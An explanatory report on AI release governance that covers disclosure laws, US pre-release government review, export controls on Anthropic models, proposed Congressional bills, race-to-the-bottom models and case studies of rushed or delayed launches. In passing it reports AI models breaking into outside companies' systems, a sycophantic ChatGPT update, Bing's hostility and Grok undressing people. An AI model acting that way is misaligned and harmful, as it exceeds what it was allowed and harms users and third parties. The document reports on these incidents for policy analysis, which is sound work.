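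Disclosure rules encourage vague promises, which weakens the case for such rules. A promise of "sufficient" testing is much harder to break than a promise of 20 days of testing. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with more flexible goals less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It did not give the law as a main reason, but any company's lawyers would now have cause to prefer the newer wording. California could counter this by requiring frameworks to include measurable conditions, as the European code does for its risk levels.

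The American fines are also small. The smallest of California's large developers, with revenue of $500 million a year, earns about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. For the company in the example, it is about 53 minutes' revenue, which the company could recover by launching a day sooner. The European maximum of 3% of annual revenue is about 11 days' revenue, or $300 million for the same company.

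A large fine still deters a company only if it expects to be caught. Regulators can compare a report with the testers' records if they have enough staff to request them. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel where people who work with AI developers can report violations. GPT-4o's week of testing became public because employees talked to reporters. Under these laws, they could take their evidence to someone who can investigate.

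## United States, 2026: government review before release

No federal law requires American developers to let the government test a model before release. Officials have tested some unreleased models since 2024 under voluntary agreements, and they sought a larger role in 2026. For 18 days in June, they imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. By December, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would let the government block a release, but none had passed.

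### From testing agreements to a presidential order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the Commerce Department. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. These agreements let CAISI look for problems but gave it no power to delay a launch.

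*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called the government's May announcement "a sharp reversal" of the White House's hands-off policy. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) traced the change to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched by then.

President Donald Trump was due to sign an order on government reviews on 21 May, but he postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". The draft would have given the government up to 90 days to review a new model. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

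The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out how a review should work. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Since the partners also receive the model before the public, the government could have it for well over a month before public release. But because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could meet the terms by offering two days, and no law requires it to offer any.

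The order rules out using these provisions to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers kept control of their release dates. It also expected the voluntary terms to end up in government contracts, where a company could less easily ignore them.

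The review covers only hacking, not biological weapons, loss of control, or everyday harms to users. The order gives the main decision to the NSA. It does not mention CAISI and only requires officials to consult CAISI's parent agency.

### The export-licence letter

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic employees, could access Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, wherever that person lived. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

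Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can send privately to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 law lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

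Both grounds apply to exports, and it is doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. People who use Fable 5 send and receive text but never obtain the model's weights. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains that handing technology or source code to a foreigner counts as an export under the department's rules, while "theoretical or potential access" does not. It calls the government's likely reading "a considerable stretch". Mayer Brown adds that the department advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress is also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which the department would hardly need if it already had that power.

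The government's best reply is that access can transfer some of the technology through distillation, in which a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay answers that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program in the United States as an export. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. That worry could justify controls on certain countries, but it is a poor reason to cut off ordinary users elsewhere, such as an accountant in Canada.

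Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The episode did not settle whether the department had the authority it claimed.

### Was this licensing without a statute?

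Critics can fairly call the letter a licensing scheme that Congress never approved. The ban on licensing in the order of 2 June does not rebut this criticism, because it limits only what that part of the order authorises. Lutnick based the licence requirement on an older law, which Congress wrote to control exports and which contains no standard for judging whether a chatbot is safe to release. The letter also set no test that Anthropic could pass to get its models back.

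The charge also applies to what followed. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that he did not elaborate. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the coming weeks. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but the request was not easy to refuse because two weeks earlier the government had forced a competitor's best products off the market with a letter.

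Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described the beginnings of a regime that gives the government control over releases. This slightly overstates the evidence, which shows officials influencing two companies' launches that month but does not establish a general rule.

Anthropic does not object to government vetoes in principle. Two days before the letter, it had proposed a testing system modelled on aviation safety, in which officials could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. After the letter, it repeated that the government should have this power, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

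Much of this account is well supported, though the reasons for the decisions are less certain. The government did not publish the letter, but Reuters saw a copy on 15 June (Miami Herald, 2026), and Bloomberg published one the next day.

| Event | Well documented | Only reported |
|---|---|---|
| Postponed order, May | Trump disliked parts of the draft | Calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and industry leaders changed his mind |
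| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | The licence requirement, and Lutnick's stated fear of foreign military intelligence | Warnings from Amazon and other companies prompted the letter; officials worried about a South Korean partner's links to China |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI said it had shared its partners' participation with the government | The government approved the partners |
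| Review framework, August | A White House official said it was complete | It would resemble the reviews already under way |

The military explanation and the one about Amazon's warning are compatible, since a way around the safeguards matters more if a foreign intelligence service could use it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). His testimony confirms that one department could act alone, at least until somebody challenged the decision.

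### The September accord and the SI Force

Officials finished the detailed framework for voluntary reviews by their 1 August deadline and arranged to brief the leading developers, but did not publish it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Outsiders cannot judge whether a review was thorough if they don't know what it was supposed to include.

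On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's tests in May, did not sign. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

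Days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a task force of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. The name follows Trump's instruction to federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that the group had 120 days to analyse AI's risks and opportunities, which puts its report in early February 2027. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

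The SI Force negotiates with companies and has so far relied on their promises. The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

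The companies are therefore supposed to hire auditors a month before their own standards are due. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its standards, but if those standards are weak, the company's next model may still be unsafe. A company could also meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, then release several models before the auditor reports on any of them.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on similar proposals from OpenAI, Khan (2026) wrote that the necessary pool "does not meaningfully exist today". She also noted that auditors depend on the companies that pay them, and suggested that the government could do the work itself, since there are only about five leading developers. In a letter to Senate leaders, a coalition of advocacy groups asked for compulsory, independent audits under standards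 set by the government (ARI, 2026).

Government testers can lack independence too. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the Commerce Department's center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center appears to be CAISI under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This arrangement could give the center's findings more influence, but it could also let political staff soften them before a favoured company's launch.

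### Who would test, and who could say no

On the day Trump signed the June order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would examine each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and its response. Federal agencies would not be allowed to use models that had skipped a recognised evaluation, which would give developers some commercial reason to take part.

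Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a government power to block unsafe models by September. Their terms are known only from a Reuters report based on four unnamed sources, summarised by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Three other bills are further along. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

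| Proposal | Who tests | Standard | Who can block | When time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | Security agencies, if the developer agrees | Classified tests of hacking ability | Nobody | The developer can go ahead |
| OpenAI's plan | CAISI | Abilities, safeguards and remaining risk, by methods CAISI would develop | Nobody | The developer can release without penalty |
| Senate talks | Still in dispute | A duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophe | The government, though a company could go to court | No published text |
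| FRONTIER Act, July version | Private verifiers with a government licence | Expected benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | The block lapses after 45 or 90 days |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations under a new regulator | The regulator's conditions for approval | The government, by withholding approval | The model waits for approval |

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is still a discussion draft. It has the same basic structure as the other two bills but is more prescriptive than the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest in requiring approval before release. Hashim and colleagues wrote that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

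Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would interfere with fewer launches. The July version (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026) would require a private verifier only for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary.

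The secretary could then suspend the model's release, development or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewing the final order would require a new finding. The secretary would have to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. No federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way, including by sending another export-control letter.

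The bill's weak point is its standard. If a verifier must weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, a very useful model can pass even though it is more dangerous than a less useful one that fails. People will also disagree about how many medical discoveries, for example, would justify a given chance of disaster.

The proposals also differ over state laws. OpenAI wanted a federal system to replace state rules on the same risks, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked new state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. Khan had warned that Congress could override working state rules years before CAISI had the methods to replace them.

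### What happens when the tester is late

OpenAI's plan includes a legal deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI misses the deadline because it lacks people or equipment, the developer can release the model without penalty. The purpose is reasonable, since an agency should not be able to block a product by delaying its evaluation. But a shortage of government staff can also leave a compulsory test unfinished when the model is released.

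A simple calculation shows how. If CAISI has S evaluators, the law allows T days, N models arrive together and each evaluation takes W person-days, then the share of the required work that CAISI can finish in time is at most

S × T / (N × W),

up to a limit of 100%. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 evaluators have 30 days and each model needs 600 person-days of work. CAISI can then finish two models in time. If four arrive together, it can do only half the work. It must either leave two models unfinished or give all four half the attention they need.

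Developers often release models close together because they watch one another. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-4o the day before Google's conference. The tester would therefore fall behind most often when competition was strongest. A company could also make the tester more likely to miss a deadline by submitting a model in a busy month or answering questions slowly.

Khan notes that an earlier House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, but she thinks hiring experts will be harder than funding the work, because AI companies can pay them much more. When an evaluation runs late, she suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission to release the model. In the example, another 30 days would be enough to finish evaluating all four models.

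The default also determines who is harmed when CAISI is understaffed. If a model is released automatically when its evaluation is late, the developer loses nothing and the public bears the extra risk. If the developer has to wait instead, it loses sales and has a good reason to lobby for a larger CAISI. But an unlimited wait would let officials block a model indefinitely without finding anything wrong with it. A short extension, with a further delay only if the tester gives a reason that a court can review, avoids both problems.

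Even a completed evaluation would not stop a release under OpenAI's plan. Khan compares the arrangement to a well-funded government red team with a duty to disclose its results. She accepts that there is a case for not letting a single official block publication. For most risks, bad publicity and later lawsuits may be enough to make a company listen, but they cannot undo a catastrophe. In September OpenAI asked Congress for "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The June version would hardly have worked as a gate, because nobody could have used it to block a release.

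### Objections to government review

The most obvious complaint from developers is delay. A month is a long time when competitors release models every few weeks, and holding back a model that finds software flaws keeps it from defenders as well as attackers. However, a government review can run alongside the company's own tests. A 30-day review would therefore add little delay for a company that tested for the 20 business days suggested in the European code, but much more for one that planned to test for a week.

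Favouritism is a more serious objection because officials can help choose which organisations get a powerful model first, under a framework they have not published. When Lutnick partly lifted the block on Mythos 5, organisations on his list could use the model while their competitors waited. European officials were frustrated to find that their access depended on decisions in Washington. This is a stronger argument for published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal than against review. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would come with written reasons and a right of appeal, and Congress would receive a copy of each order.

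Some opponents fear that reviews will help foreign rivals, especially in China, by slowing only American companies. The effect depends on how much time a review adds. An American developer with a six-month lead loses a sixth of it if a review adds a full month, but may lose only a few days if the review overlaps with its own tests. Chinese companies also face a government check before launching at home. Broad export controls are more likely than reviews to help foreign competitors, because they leave customers abroad with no American product to buy.

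Government testers can miss faults that appear only in use. A classified test of hacking ability would not have found Bing's hostility in long conversations or the flattery in ChatGPT's April 2025 update. OpenAI's plan would cover more dangers than the June order does, but it also focuses on catastrophes. Khan calls this focus defensible because catastrophes are the worst harms, but also convenient for developers because it leaves out the everyday harms that are costly for them to prevent.

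Supporters of review can answer that no single check has to catch everything. The FRONTIER Act combines reports before release with continuing assessment by verifiers and a power to suspend models already in use, so officials could act on a catastrophic danger they had missed. This does not help with faults like Bing's or ChatGPT's, which fall outside all of the bill's definitions of catastrophe. Finding them before release would still be up to the developer.

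## How far competition explains the shortened safety work

Employees, plaintiffs and some company leaders have blamed competition for hurried releases. Their claim is both that a rival made a company release sooner and that the earlier date reduced its safety work. Each part needs its own evidence, because a company can bring a launch forward after finishing its tests, or neglect a test it had months to run.

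### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) used a simple model to show why teams racing to build the first very powerful AI might neglect safety even though they all fear a disaster. They considered a race in which coming second is worth much less than winning.

In the model, each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

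Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which gives it an expected value of about s − D. If it stays behind, its expected value is s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

s − D > s(1 − e), or s > D/e.

The leader can raise its safety to D/e, up to a maximum of 1, before the follower has a reason to overtake.

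| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

If the leader in the first row chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the follower could overtake by choosing a level just under 0.3. The follower would accept a 70% chance of disaster because losing is worth nothing to it.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If e is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk for two teams is 50% when neither knows its own capability or the other's, and 67% when each knows both. With five fully informed teams, it is 83%. Chatbot developers are closer to the informed case, since they can see from public benchmarks roughly how near their rivals are.

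*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing an AI race game were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. Players also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round, so one player's risk-taking could spread to the other.

### What the model leaves out

A chatbot company that loses users to a rival in May can win them back with a better chatbot in August, so being first is worth less than it is in the race model, which has a single finish line. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race with many rounds, in which teams that ignore safety move faster and save money but bear the risk of an accident themselves. This version is closer to the position of a company with a reputation to protect.

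In the 2013 model, by contrast, a disaster is equally bad for every team, whoever causes it. The model omits lawsuits and lost customers, which would hurt mainly the careless developer. Chatbot developers do face these costs, but sometimes only long after a release. The first family to sue over GPT-4o did so 15 months after its launch, too late to affect the release decision.

Developers can also withdraw most chatbots, as OpenAI did with its flattering update. This limits the harm from a bad release, but it may encourage a company to risk one. The percentages in the table are therefore no guide to the risk from a real product. The more useful prediction is that a company will take fewer precautions when a rival is close and losing would do it serious harm.

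### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google announced LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, in May 2021. When ChatGPT appeared 18 months later, Google had not yet put such a chatbot into its main products. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation, drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Employees said the company had been wary of the technology's power and of the ethical problems of building it into search.

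In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red" over the competition. According to the employees, the leaders decided that the public might forgive the faults of products labelled "experiments". Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the staff who reviewed products that some compromises might be necessary. Child safety would still need a score of 100%, but 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

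Google then prepared Bard, a chatbot that first ran on a version of LaMDA. One employee who tested it wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February, another employee posted a message asking the company not to launch it, and nearly 7,000 people saw the message. People familiar with the matter said that in March Gennai overruled her team's finding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Google opened it to the public soon afterwards.

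Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the team's list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger protections and disclaimers. Her account leaves little doubt that the leaders knew of serious concerns.

Google lowered its standards within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, which is among the best evidence that competition can have this effect. But Google had also learned from ChatGPT that millions of people were willing to use a chatbot that made things up, so releasing an unreliable one may have seemed less damaging to its reputation than before.

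Google's review process was also weak before the race to release chatbots began. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary, and Google had pushed out both leaders of its ethical AI team by February 2021. Competition explains the sudden hurry better than it explains why reviewers had so little power to resist it. Some staff, however, thought that the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

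### "Code red" and GPT-5.2

Three years later, Google put pressure on OpenAI by releasing Gemini 3, which topped industry leaderboards, in November 2025. On 1 December, Sam Altman declared OpenAI's own "code red". In his memo, he promised a new reasoning model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, Fortune (2025) reported. Sources told The Verge that OpenAI had moved the release of GPT-5.2 up to 9 December from later in the month (Sun, 2025). OpenAI released it on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

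Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, also reported that, according to OpenAI, selected business customers had been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean it existed before the code red. In Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), Simo denied the release was rushed and said the model was safer than its predecessors on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance.

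Her account and The Verge's can both be true, since a company can spend months on a model and still release it a week or two early. The customer trials show that GPT-5.2 was not a last-minute product, but they are weaker evidence about safety, because companies such as Notion and Box were mainly testing how well it did office work.

The phrase "code red" is also less revealing than it sounds. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Bloomberg that the company had declared several of them to focus staff on one goal (*OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reported that this time Altman wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks. Moving staff from video to ChatGPT could even mean that more people were available to find ChatGPT's faults.

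But Altman also wanted to make more use of people's ratings in training, and Inside Telecom's *OpenAI Races Ahead in a Code Red Push for GPT-5.2* reported that some staff were worried about this. Their concern was what OpenAI was training the model to do, which a later launch would not have changed. Competition clearly set OpenAI's priorities that December and probably affected the release date. The evidence that competition cut short any safety work is much weaker than for GPT-4o, where the testers' representative confirmed that the schedule was compressed.

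### Products held back despite rivals

In July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, days before its planned release. He said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. Chinese developers were releasing strong open models that summer, so waiting put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. But Altman pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were public. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, after testing a copy fine-tuned for misuse in biology and cybersecurity. That spring, it had reportedly been limiting this kind of test to older models.

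OpenAI held back ChatGPT's "adult mode" for longer. Altman announced in October 2025 that verified adults could have erotic conversations from December. OpenAI then moved the feature to early 2026 because it was still working on telling teenagers from adults. In March it postponed the feature again to concentrate on the chatbot's intelligence, personality and ability to offer help unprompted, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI delays adult mode for ChatGPT as core features take priority* (2026). Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely.

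OpenAI's shelved "Adult Mode" for ChatGPT had serious safety problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which summarised a Financial Times report, said that OpenAI had trouble retraining models it had built to avoid sexual content. When engineers used sexual material in training, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that the company's well-being advisers unanimously opposed the feature and that its age-checking system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. If that rate applied to all of ChatGPT's 100 million weekly underage users, the system would have treated about 12 million of them as adults.

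OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. Some investors asked why it would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". TechSpot connected their worries with the scandal two months earlier over Grok undressing people in images. xAI had been first to market with a sexually permissive chatbot, and its experience made the same move less attractive to OpenAI. Competition for ordinary users also made adult mode look like a distraction.

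This case is consistent with the race model, which predicts more caution when e is low. Losing the market for erotic chatbots to xAI would have done OpenAI little harm, which corresponds to a low e. The open-weight delay is harder to reconcile with the model, which does not distinguish between products a company can withdraw and products it cannot.

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 fits the competition explanation worst. The company was behind when it interrupted training on the models it planned to release. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, and that Altman admitted OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in pretraining. According to both the model and the experiment, a team that is behind should take more risks. OpenAI instead slowed down after its model had broken into another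 company's systems. Such an accident can lead to lawsuits and regulatory action against one developer while its rivals carry on.

### Explanations other than a deadline

Software companies normally release small changes often and fix problems afterwards. This habit is older than the AI race and suits products whose faults are easy to see and reverse. It largely explains the Grok instructions of July 2025, which xAI introduced as a code change and might have released in the same way if it had no competitors.

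In other cases a delay would have helped little because the release process didn't include the necessary test. OpenAI could have run its existing tests on the April 2025 update for another month without measuring sycophancy. Competition may still have contributed, since a company that assigns its best people to catching up with a rival has fewer left to design tests. Establishing this would require looking at staffing and budgets over several years, not just the date of one launch.

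Usage targets are harder to separate from competition. Any company that sells subscriptions benefits when people return, even if it has no rivals, but rivals make the target more urgent. In his "Code Orange" message, for example, Nick Turley combined a warning about competitive pressure with a goal for daily users. Unlike the mechanism in the race model, a usage target affects how a company trains its chatbot even when no launch is near.

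A company can also choose to make its product less restricted to stand out. xAI's marketing of Grok as less restricted was a competitive strategy, but it did not depend on releasing before rivals. Even if every rival had agreed to wait six months, xAI could have spent the time building the same product.

Competition over release dates is therefore most convincing as an explanation when staff had planned particular work and a fixed launch date left too little time for it. GPT-4o's tests fit this description. The extra training that OpenAI thought Bing needed also fits, if the Wall Street Journal's sources are right.

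### Careful releases that nobody reports

The known cases are a biased sample of releases, so counting them can make competition look more important than it is. Employees who see a company rush out a famous product the day before a rival's conference have a story that newspapers will want. They have little reason to call a reporter when the company delays a routine update for three days to repair a fault.

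Suppose, with invented figures, that developers make 100 releases, 50 of them close to a rival's launch, and hurry ten in each half. Rivalry then makes no difference to how often they hurry. If reporters learn of half the hurried releases near a rival's launch but only a tenth of the other hurried releases, they will write about five from the first group and one from the second. Five of the six known cases will appear to support the competition theory, although it is false in this example.

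Launches are also so frequent that many will fall close together by chance. If a company's rivals make 30 notable releases a year on random dates, there is a 44% chance that at least one comes within three days of any given launch. Launching close to a rival's release therefore does little to show that a company was responding to that rival, unless there is also evidence of how it chose the date.

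The known cases can also understate how often releases are hurried, because some hurried releases cause no visible harm and their testers never speak. Companies, meanwhile, have good reason to publicise a delay that makes them look responsible. A fairer study would start from a complete list of a developer's releases, with the planned and actual length of testing for each, and compare those near a rival's launch with the rest. Companies hold most of those records, but the testing details that developers must now report to the European Commission could eventually make part of the comparison possible.

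### Slowing down together

If each company cuts safety work because it expects the others to, they might all prefer an agreement to stop cutting it. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield made this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that every company can end up spending less on safety than it would like without improving its position. For example, if two rivals each drop a month of tests, they launch in the same order as before, but with less-tested products.

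Askell and her coauthors argued that companies cooperate more easily when they trust one another to keep their word, gain more from cooperating, and lose little if a rival breaks the agreement. Outside inspection could build that trust. A promise to share any enormous profits, the subject of *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), could reduce how much a company loses when a rival wins, lowering e in the race model.

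A company may also have reasons to slow down without an agreement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing increases the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race too. If that is right, restraint can be in a company's own interest. The argument applies less well to everyday chatbot faults, where the company that hurries may gain the users while other people suffer most of the harm.

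In July 2026, senior employees at several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Fortune (2026) reported that after OpenAI's pause in August, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was important to start building tools for coordinating such slowdowns between companies and countries. Anthropic said that month that it did not need to slow down, but by early September it had also paused some training, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic may have been following OpenAI's example, but both companies' models had also broken into outside systems, so each would have had a reason to pause regardless of what the other did.

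Altman then told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The next day Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to cooperate on a slower pace. He thought the government should mediate or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed common federal requirements but said the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also responded favourably that day.

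Amodei had reason to ask, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer. Good intentions are not a complete defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers ban competitive bidding among its members, even though the society argued that low bids would endanger the public.

On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies that make them. They allege that the public exchange of 12 September was part of an illegal agreement to develop AI more slowly, which would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They trace the coordination to the July statement. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the subscribers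 object to the companies substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down on its own.

The plaintiffs have a fair point about accountability. If four companies agree privately on how careful to be, none can win customers by being more careful, and the public has no say in the standard. But leaders who praise the same essay have not necessarily agreed to anything. The complaint would be much stronger if it identified a date, a limit on training or a release that the companies had jointly postponed. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra before the exchange, and its November release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is hard to reconcile with a firm agreement to hold back new models.

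Companies could reduce the legal risk by agreeing on how to test models and setting their own release dates. OpenAI has said it will work with other developers on common standards "with or without government support". An agreement on testing would make a shortened test easier to recognise, though the pressure to launch first would remain. An agreement on pace would need more help from the federal government, but President Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation that September and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

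Without an agreement, a company that slows down bears the expense alone. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems after the Hugging Face breach had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also promised not to charge customers for the extra monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A rival without comparable monitoring could use the same computing power to train its next model.
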